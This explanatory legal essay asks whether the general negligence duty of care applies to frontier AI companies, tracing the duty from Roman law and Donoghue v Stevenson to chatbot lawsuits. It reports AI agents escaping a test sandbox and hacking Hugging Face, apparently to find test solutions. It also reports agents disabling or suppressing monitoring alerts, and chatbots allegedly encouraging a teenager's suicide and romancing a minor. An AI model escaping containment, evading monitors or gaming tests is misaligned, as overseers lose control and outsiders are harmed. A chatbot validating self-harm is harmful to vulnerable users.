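# Does the General Duty to Avoid Causing Harm Bind Frontier AI Companies?

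## What is the general duty to avoid harming others through risky activity?

The general duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care that one's own risky conduct does not injure other people. It belongs to tort law, the part of private law that lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury. The duty applies without any agreement, so drivers owe it to pedestrians they have never met, and it can cover a new kind of danger without a new statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that the duty covers a vast range of risky activities by default, and that a person or company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. They say it binds frontier AI companies, which are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and use or release them.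 Courts shaped the duty in disputes over ginger beer and car wheels, and the argument for extending it to AI rests on the principles from those disputes.

### From a Roman maxim to the American Restatement

Around the early third century, the Roman jurist Ulpian gave the principles of law as "Live uprightly, injure no man, give every man his due" (translated in *The Digest of Justinian*, 1904). Lawyers still cite the middle precept in Latin, as *neminem laedere*. The maxim itself gave nobody a claim for money. Roman claimants relied on the *lex Aquilia*, a statute of 287 or 286 BC on damage to things. Jansen (2012), in *Law of Torts/Delict, General and Lex Aquilia*, traces every general provision on fault liability in continental Europe back to this statute. Roman jurists discussing it framed the terms for damage, unlawfulness and fault that continental lawyers still use. Unlike modern courts,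 they treated the payment as a sanction for a wrong and gave little thought to compensating the victim. Later civil lawyers turned the same legal actions into a means of compensation.

English law had no such general provision. Its judges recognised separate wrongs, among them trespass, nuisance and defamation, and a claimant had to fit the facts into one of them. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, describes the historical common-law position as virtually the opposite of a general duty. One English judge, Brett, tried to state a general rule in *Heaven v. Pender* (1883), writing that a person has a duty to use ordinary care whenever anyone of ordinary sense would see that his carelessness would endanger another's person or property. The other two judges refused to follow him, according to Sapienza University of Rome's *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a summary of the case in which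 his idea prevailed. Before that case, someone injured by a defective product normally sued the seller for breach of contract, and someone who had bought nothing usually had no claim.

On 26 August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. By her account, a decomposing snail floated out as the friend poured the last of the bottle, and she later fell ill with gastro-enteritis. She had no contract with the café or with David Stevenson, who made the drink, but she sued Stevenson anyway. The first Scottish judge ruled in her favour, and the appeal judges of the Court of Session overturned his decision. The case then went to the House of Lords, the United Kingdom's highest court at the time. In *M'Alister (or Donoghue) (Pauper) Appellant; and Stevenson Respondent* (1932), which lawyers call *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the judges had to decide only whether a manufacturer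 owed her any duty if her allegations were true.

They held by three votes to two that he did. Lord Atkin reasoned that the particular duties in the law reports must have some element in common, which he identified as a legal version of the command to love one's neighbour: "you must not injure your neighbour". A person must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that he can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure his neighbours. Atkin defined neighbours as people so closely and directly affected by the act that the person ought to have them in mind when he does it. They need not live near him or have a contract with him.

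Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, thought it close to outrageous to make a manufacturer answer to the public for every bottle that left his factory, because he could neither investigate nor insure against claims from all over Scotland. Any company that supplies a product to millions of strangers can make the same complaint. Atkin replied that without such liability the poisoned consumer would have no remedy against anyone. The retailer had not been careless, since he could not have inspected a sealed bottle, and the consumer often had no contract to sue on.

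How much the case decided is disputed. Atkin's closing proposition was only that a manufacturer owes care to the consumer when its product is meant to reach them unaltered, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. His neighbour principle is far wider, and neither of the other two majority judges expressly endorsed it. In *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (2014), a speech, Justice James Edelman of the Supreme Court of Western Australia accepted the result but attacked much of the reasoning, while granting that Atkin's general words had had a "staggering historical influence". No court tried the facts. Stevenson died in November 1932, and his executors settled two years later, reportedly for £200.

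American courts had reached a similar position earlier. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a man was injured when a wheel collapsed on the car he had bought from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully if it can foresee that a carelessly made one would endanger life and knows that people other than the direct buyer will use it. Atkin cited that judgment as a statement of the principles he wanted to adopt.

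The most general modern American statement of this duty is section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 2010 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Restatements set out judge-made law as rules, which bind a court only once it adopts them. Under section 7, an actor ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care when its conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Courts may make exceptions only for a class of cases, and they must state the principle or policy that justifies them. Atkin made the duty depend on whom the defendant should have had in mind, whereas under section 7 it ordinarily arises from creating the risk.

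### The four elements of negligence

Owing a duty is only the first part of a claim. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018) gives the standard list of what a claimant must prove: a duty to conform to a standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages.

Suppose a contractor digs a trench across a footpath and goes home at dusk without leaving a lamp or a barrier. A woman walking home in the dark falls in and breaks her wrist. The contractor owed her a duty because the trench endangered everyone who used the path. The contractor breached that duty because a reasonable contractor would have left a lamp, since someone was likely to fall, a fall could break bones, and a lamp costs little. Section 3 of the Restatement lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the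 primary considerations in judging reasonable care. These are much harder to weigh when the risk comes from an AI model than when it comes from a trench.

Causation has two parts. The woman must show that she would not have been hurt if the contractor had taken care. If a street light already lit the trench brightly and she walked into it while reading her phone, an extra lamp might have changed nothing. The injury must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. If she climbs out unhurt but misses her bus because of the delay, and a falling branch hits her at the bus stop, the contractor would not have to pay for that injury. The missing lamp helped bring it about, but falling branches are not among the risks that make it careless to leave a trench unlit. There is also no claim without damage, so a walker who sees the trench and steps round it can recover nothing, even though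 the contractor was just as careless.

In American courts, judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries decide whether the defendant breached it, at least where "reasonable minds can differ" (quoted in Steenson, 2023). A ruling that there was no duty can therefore end a case before any jury hears it, which is why American courts argue about whether foreseeability belongs to the question of duty or of breach. In 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 7 and took the foreseeability of the risk out of the duty question, leaving the jury to consider it when deciding whether the defendant was careful.

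Arizona's supreme court, by contrast, declined to adopt section 7 in a suit that Ernest Quiroz's family brought against the company Reynolds. The family alleged that Quiroz's father had carried asbestos home from the company's plant on his work clothes and that the exposure killed Quiroz. The court upheld the trial judge's ruling that Reynolds owed Quiroz no duty. An Arizona claimant must therefore first point to a recognised relationship or a public policy that creates the duty. Steenson reports that other states have also rejected the Restatement's approach, while some still decide duty by foreseeability without mentioning it. A company sued over the same conduct in both states could face a jury in Iowa but win an early dismissal in Arizona.

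### Why creating a risk differs from failing to rescue

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, open with the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. American law requires the driver to use reasonable care to avoid the collision, but a bystander who sees the danger has no duty even to shout a warning. Lawyers call a driver's failure to use that care misfeasance and the bystander's inaction nonfeasance.

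A person who creates a risk can be liable for failing to act. A driver's fault may consist entirely of failing to brake, and a contractor's of leaving a trench he dug unlit. One separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance* explains that both are still liable because a careless omission counts just as a careless act does when the person's whole course of conduct has created a risk of physical harm. A neighbour who notices the unlit trench from her window and goes to bed did not create the risk, so she owes nothing in law to a walker who falls in, whatever others may think of her.

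Part of the justification is the view that each person has a right not to be injured by others but no general right to their help. Edelman gives a version of this view as the reason for keeping liability for omissions narrow. There is also a practical reason, which is that the driver is one identifiable person who controls the danger, whereas a duty to rescue would fall on everyone on the street, with no obvious way to choose among them.

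Under section 37 of the Restatement, someone whose conduct created no risk has no duty by default, but the sections after it list many exceptions based on relationships and circumstances. A shop owes reasonable care to a customer who collapses in an aisle, though the other shoppers do not. Someone whose earlier conduct left behind a continuing danger must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was careful. Edelman adds older examples, such as the innkeeper who had to accept a stranger able to pay, and an Australian case, *Brodie v Singleton Shire Council* (2001), in which a truck driver sued a local council after a bridge collapsed under him. The majority of Australia's highest court held the council liable for failing to maintain the bridge because it physically controlled the source of the danger.

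Stapleton (2009) found a more basic weakness. Whether courts start from a duty or from no duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct "creates a risk", but the Restatement does not define that phrase, and its meaning is not self-evident. This hardly matters in the trench case, but it matters a great deal when a defendant supplies something that a third person then uses to do harm, because the defendant will describe its own part as a failure to stop someone else. Companies that supply general-purpose AI are in that position whenever a user uses a model to harm a stranger.

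### Fault, strict liability and regulation

Negligence is liability for fault, so a contractor that took every reasonable precaution is not liable if somebody still falls into its trench. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove causation and damage but need not show that the defendant was careless. American courts treat blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning an uncommon one that stays highly risky even when done with care. If the contractor used explosives to open the trench and a fragment hit a passer-by, they would therefore generally hold it liable, however carefully it had laid the charges.

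European legislatures and courts turned to strict liability when nineteenth-century industry showed the limits of liability based on fault. Prussia introduced it for ultra-hazardous activities in 1838, and French judges developed a broad liability for damage done by things in a person's keeping. Jansen points out that horse-drawn coaches still killed far more people than trains, but the engines looked more dangerous and a single accident could now destroy a whole district. He also doubts that fault and strict liability are separate. He sees a sliding scale between them, because courts often find negligence where nobody did anything blameworthy, on the ground that a business should bear the costs of the risks it runs.

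Both forms of liability operate after the event, when an injured person sues for money. A regulator can act earlier. A city might require a permit for the trench, send an inspector at dusk and fine the contractor for the missing lamp even if nobody came near it. For AI, van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish rules that mandate safety practices in advance, penalties for companies that break them, and damages once harm has happened. They argue that the prospect of damages also encourages precautions, because a company that expects to pay for injuries will spend money on avoiding them. Jansen is more sceptical about accident law in general. He thinks its preventive effect is secondary at best where an insurer pays the award, as it nearly always does for personal injuries. The two views are compatible if the defendant's insurer charges more for careless conduct, or if the possible loss is too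 large or too unusual to insure.

### Where a frontier AI company can create risk

A frontier AI company can endanger other people well before it has a customer. Training can give a model dangerous abilities, and testing can expose outsiders to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Thieves may copy the stored model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that make it work. Employees may also run the model on company systems with internet access, where its errors can affect outsiders. When the company offers access through an interface, such as a chat page or a connection for other firms' software, the model stays on servers the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, add safeguards and cut off users. With an open-weight release, the company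 gives up that control, because anyone can copy the published weights, run them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall them.

Writers on frontier AI usually say that a company "deploys" a model when it puts the model to use, inside the company or by offering it to others. The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence, defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. Under the Act, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the "provider". If a bank screens loan applicants with a system bought from an AI developer, the bank is the deployer under the Act, although in the industry's usual sense the developer deployed the model first.

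## Does the duty apply to frontier AI companies without any AI law?

The prevailing argument is that it does, because the general duty of care has no exemption for new technology. Training, storing, testing and releasing powerful AI models can all create foreseeable risks of physical injury, so a company that does these things already owes the duty without any AI law. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and was one of van der Merwe's co-authors in 2024, holds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

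### The argument step by step

Few American lawyers would dispute the general rule, set out in section 7 of the Restatement, that creating a risk is ordinarily enough to give rise to a duty of care. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the Civil Code has since 1872 made everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Choi (2024) observes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that defendants do not contest duty in most negligence cases. The starting point varies by state, however, and Arizona requires a recognised relationship or a public policy to establish a duty.

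History supports the claim that new technology gets no exemption. Cardozo applied the duty to car makers and Atkin applied it to a bottler, both without relying on a statute written for the product. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on the site Hyperdimensional, describes tort liability as "an ambient legal phenomenon", present in principle unless a law removes it. A company that wants an exemption therefore has to find one in a statute or persuade a court to create one.

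Whether AI development creates foreseeable physical risk is a question of fact, and the companies have supplied much of the evidence. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's reports in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from public release because of its hacking abilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect such acknowledgements to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable. A company that studies its models' dangers and publishes the results is therefore also producing evidence for future claimants. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that governments also need to regulate in advance, but does not propose that courts drop the duty.

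Foreseeability is harder to show for distant victims. Choi notes that companies offer many AI services free to the public, so some later use may injure a person nobody could have foreseen at release. He expects some courts to hold that the company owed that person no duty, and others to treat the problem as one of causation. The choice matters because juries decide causation more often than duty.

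Ramakrishnan is an author of each of the leading statements of the default argument. With Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, he wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers on duty, breach and causation when models cause large-scale harm. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as reporters for the American Law Institute's project on the subject. Reporters draft the Institute's texts, so judges may also encounter his views under its name. Choi separately reaches a similar conclusion, saying courts need not wait for legislation before they hear negligence claims against AI developers.

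Ramakrishnan acknowledges that most legal scholars have thought negligence a poor fit for AI and have preferred strict liability, product liability or a rule that makes companies liable for their models as employers are for employees. They disagree with him about which rules courts should adopt, so the ordinary duty still applies until a court or legislature adopts another rule. The larger gap is in the case law. Van der Merwe and colleagues conceded in 2024 that there were few if any cases on companies developing general-purpose models, and the suits that have reached the courts since then mostly concern chatbot users, so the argument that the duty covers work inside the laboratory rests on general principle.

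### Duties before anything is released

Ramakrishnan favours negligence largely because the duty follows a company's conduct at every stage, including those that come before any sale.

Training an AI agent, a system that takes actions on computers by itself, can expose outsiders to harm. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* recounts one episode from the state's complaint against OpenAI. During a training run on 20 September 2026, an agent allegedly got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run went on for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the agent had damaged somebody's computers in those two hours, the delay would have been obvious evidence of breach. A company that carelessly trains a dangerous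 model but deletes it before it hurts anyone owes no damages.

If criminals steal a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital, the company will say that the criminals are responsible. Choi confirms that there is usually no duty to prevent other people from doing harm, but he notes an exception for a defendant who actively increased the danger. A developer that built a model with dangerous abilities and then guarded it badly would struggle to present itself as a bystander. Van der Merwe and colleagues list careless storage, along with careless development and release, as a possible ground of liability. The argument is plausible, but a court would have to extend the exception to a new kind of property.

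Testing differs because the company may bring out the dangerous behaviour on purpose. Testers often remove a model's safeguards because they learn little about whether it can do a task if it refuses to try. A chemist may likewise need to set off an explosive to learn its strength, and the neighbours are entitled to a building that will hold the blast. A dangerous test may be worth allowing because it is useful, but the danger is a reason to spend more on containment.

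AI companies also use their models for ordinary internal work, and there the duty resembles that of any business whose machinery could injure people outside it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint points to an early October 2026 report in which OpenAI said it had found that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that knows this and leaves the agents connected to the internet would struggle to claim that an attack on an outsider was a surprise.

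### How a court could find no duty

A judge can accept all of this and still end the case by ruling that the company owed no duty. Choi describes a no-duty ruling as a judgment that a whole category of claims lies outside negligence law. It would be the best way for an AI company to win, because the claimant might never see the company's internal documents.

California courts decide whether to make such an exception by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). These include how foreseeable and certain the injury was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, the prevention of future harm, the burden that a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. An AI company would rely mainly on the burden to the community, arguing that the threat of lawsuits would slow research that benefits everyone.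 Those benefits are one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for opposing strict liability. But he thinks negligence can already take account of them, because reasonable care depends on the burden of a precaution, including what the public would lose. On that reasoning, the benefits may excuse a company from taking one burdensome precaution, but they do not justify letting it take none.

Courts have sometimes refused to find a duty for fear of unlimited liability. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), New York's highest court held that the electricity company Con Edison owed no duty to a tenant who fell in an unlit part of his building during the 1977 blackout, because it wanted to keep liability within manageable bounds. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges could treat a large AI disaster in the same way. A worm that damaged millions of machines would raise the same concern. But a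 court can limit liability without rejecting the duty altogether. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), California's supreme court found a duty in the sort of take-home asbestos claim that Arizona's court rejected two years later, but limited it to members of the worker's household. In an AI case, a court might similarly allow claims by the owners of the machines that the worm damaged and refuse claims by every business that relied on them. Refusing all claims because the damage was too widespread would give the most protection to the companies able to do the most harm.

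Gun makers have won no-duty rulings because someone else fired the gun. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed relatives of people shot by criminals no duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns. A gun could pass through several dealers and buyers before a shooting, and the court thought the connection too remote. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they considered such liability undesirable or hard to administer, while other states have been more receptive to these claims. An AI company can use these cases when a criminal misuses its model, especially an open-weight one. The cases help less when the model still runs on the company's own servers. They hardly help at all with an accident in testing, just as a gun maker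 could not rely on *Hamilton* if its test range sent bullets into the next street.

Software companies have paid little for the damage their products do, but no law protects them from liability. The Hyperdimensional essay makes this point, while acknowledging that American attempts to pass laws assigning general liability to software developers have mostly faltered. The companies have paid little largely because faulty software usually costs its customers money, and courts tend to leave purely financial losses to the contract between the parties, as Choi explains. That reason doesn't apply to a stranger whom software injures, because the stranger has no such contract. Software companies also argue that software is a service and not a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the point, but if the companies are right, they avoid product liability and are still bound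 by the general duty under ordinary negligence law.

The best precedent from publishing is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly out of concern for the free exchange of ideas. Online services have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that bars claims treating them as the publisher of what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that Section 230 covers AI, because the system generates the output itself. Both defences matter most when a model's words cause the harm, as in the chatbot cases, and have little bearing on a stolen model or an agent that breaks into a computer.

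### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including about two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems, according to IBTimes UK. They believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be linked to tests of this kind, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other public models and datasets. OpenAI later said that the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging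 Face* cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part.

The state alleges that OpenAI agents also reached the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites during 2026. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public, though the incidents did not necessarily involve successful attacks.

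Hugging Face can claim that OpenAI owed it care without having been a customer. Under section 7, it is enough that OpenAI ran the test and that the test endangered organisations with computers on the internet. Atkin's version gives the same result, since anyone setting hundreds of agents to practise hacking ought to have outsiders in mind. OpenAI seems to have done so, because it used a sandbox to keep the agents away from them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

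OpenAI has called the incident "unprecedented", which suggests it might argue that nobody could have predicted it. That would be hard to argue, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a break-in is an unsurprising result of losing control of agents trained and tested on breaking in. OpenAI may have a better defence in the nature of the damage. The duty is firmest for injury to people and damage to property, and the published accounts mostly describe stolen credentials and access to data. If a judge treated the damage as purely financial, Hugging Face's claim could fail even though OpenAI owed a duty to test safely.

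Product liability might not apply here. It governs those who make and sell products, and OpenAI had sold nothing in this case and had not released the main model. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, theft of weights and many open-weight releases among the areas product liability leaves uncovered, even if courts eventually classify AI models as products. Negligence does not require a sale, so it is the more natural claim for an outsider in Hugging Face's position.

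At least two lawsuits have followed, neither brought by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to bar those agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how OpenAI develops its models. LASST claims it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. That would be a weak basis for negligence, because the loss is financial and did not result from damage to LASST's property. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

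California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November, pleading unfair competition and public nuisance but not negligence. A public nuisance is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, so the state can seek an order stopping the conduct without first proving one victim's losses. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The state's case still resembles negligence, because it contends that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value and that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business".

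OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In a negligence case, that reply could both hurt and help OpenAI. A danger known to the whole industry is plainly foreseeable, which supports a duty, but if every competent laboratory has trouble containing its agents, a claimant will find it harder to prove that OpenAI took too little care. Even a win for California would not settle whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, because the state's claims do not depend on one.

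## What have courts said when chatbot users were harmed?

Courts have said little, and most of it comes from one ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that, on the facts a mother alleged, the makers of a chatbot app owed her son a duty of care. The parties settled before anyone proved those facts. Many later suits concern ChatGPT and have gone to one court in San Francisco. As of early December 2026, that court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's duty.

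### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier worked on chatbots at Google, which refused to let them release one publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with that character.

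His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on claims including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue because the defendants might be legally liable if Garcia proved her allegations. She did not find that the app was defective, that anyone had been careless or that the app had caused Sewell's death.

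Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide, except on those who take custody of the person, such as hospitals. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son, and Conway noted that she cited no legal authority for treating control over the app as a substitute for custody.

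Judge Conway found a duty on a broader ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), Florida's supreme court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later Florida decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Conway reasoned that the defendants created such a risk by releasing the app to the public, that they could control that risk, and that Garcia had alleged at length that they knew of the dangers. They therefore had to reduce the risk or take sufficient precautions against it.

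This is the general duty of care in nearly the same terms as section 7 of the Restatement, and it supports the argument that the duty reaches AI companies without any AI statute. The ruling has limited authority, though, because Conway discussed duty in about two pages of a 49-page order, and a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind state courts in Florida or elsewhere. An Arizona judge, bound by that state's narrower rule on duty, could agree with her reading of Florida law and still dismiss a similar claim. Her emphasis on control also fits a company that runs its own app better than one that has published its model's weights.

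Conway also kept Google in the case, although it had not distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied the specialised computing that the model needed, and that its researchers had warned of the dangers. If that is true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. A frontier AI company that supplies its model for another firm's app could face the same two claims, although providing ordinary cloud services open to everyone would probably not be enough.

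Conway rejected only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia herself, because their conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at her son in her absence.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that its maker was careless. Chatbot companies therefore have good reason to describe what they offer as a service. Character Technologies did so in Garcia's case, and OpenAI has taken the same position, arguing in a Florida federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

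The older legal texts favour the companies. Florida follows a section of the second Restatement of Torts whose examples of products are all tangible, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have also usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to do so for the ideas in video games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a consumer to kill.

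Software that does something other than convey ideas is harder to classify, and courts have split over whether it is a product. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider its recommendation algorithms. A federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over particular functions of social media platforms. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

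Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, including the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the programming of characters to imitate human habits. She did not extend product liability to the ideas and expressions within the app.

That line is easy to apply to an age check, which exists apart from any conversation, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that stutters, claims to be a real person or agrees with everything its user says. The company chose those behaviours, but they reach the user only as words, so the company can argue that the claimant is really suing over content. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, and a higher court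 might want a narrower test.

The negligence claims do not depend on whether the app is a product, because Conway based the duty on the release of a risky app.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts count an award of damages as government action. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company relied on a long line of decisions dismissing suits over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. It also argued that its users have a constitutional right to receive what the chatbots write. It needed this argument because, as Conway observed, a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

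Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy from it. But she was not convinced that the characters' words were speech under the First Amendment. The company had compared the characters to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway wanted it to explain how a chatbot resembled them. Video games, for example, are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

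Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes any expressive choice of its own when it leaves moderation to a language model. The characters' output seemed similar to her, and she said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. She did not rule out that it was speech, so the company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

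The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force. If users' right to receive words is what matters, it is not obvious why a human must have chosen each word. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, not speakers.

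In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, FIRE also draws on *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopaedia case, to predict that companies facing broad liability for bad advice will stop their chatbots from giving much useful information. People ask chatbots about toothache, cleaning chemicals and leaking roofs, and a wrong answer about any of these could injure someone.

That is a good reason to protect a chatbot that answers factual questions, but it applies less well to an app that allegedly carried on a romance with a 14-year-old. FIRE accepts that a chatbot acting as a companion or an agent may raise different questions from one that misidentifies a mushroom. Even if a court found that chatbot output is speech, that would not necessarily end the case. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the decision FIRE bases its argument on, the Supreme Court restricted damages for defamation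 but did not abolish them.

Section 230 has been tested even less. It does not protect a service that provided the information itself, and the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company whose model composes the sentences seems to fit that description. The company's best reply is that the model responds to a user's request by recombining text other people wrote, but that is a strained account of a months-long conversation with an invented character. Conway's order contains no ruling on Section 230, and no court appears to have decided whether the statute covers what a chatbot writes.

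In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms. A defendant usually can't appeal a refusal to dismiss a case until the case ends, so the settlement removed the most likely route to an appeal ruling on duty, design and speech. The settlement is also little evidence of how strong the claim was, because companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

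Eric Goldman, an American law professor who follows internet litigation, had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might offer claimants "false hope". He also thought such lawsuits might overrun the AI industry. The Garcia settlement leaves both possibilities open.

### Raine and the ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege, based on his chat logs, that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts" and encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to an NBC News report quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

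That answer is mainly about causation. Of the uses OpenAI lists, unforeseeable use would help it most, because makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. But OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so it will struggle to show that it never expected a distressed teenager to confide in its chatbot. The Raines may find it harder to prove that Adam would have lived if OpenAI had taken more care, since suicide rarely has a single cause.

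OpenAI could also dispute that it owed a duty, and one California precedent is awkward for the parents. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional help. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's relationship with its user is even weaker than a pastor's with a parishioner. The parents' best reply is that the pastors only failed to rescue someone, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made their son's danger worse. If a court accepts that description, the case concerns a risk that OpenAI created, which is where the general duty is strongest.

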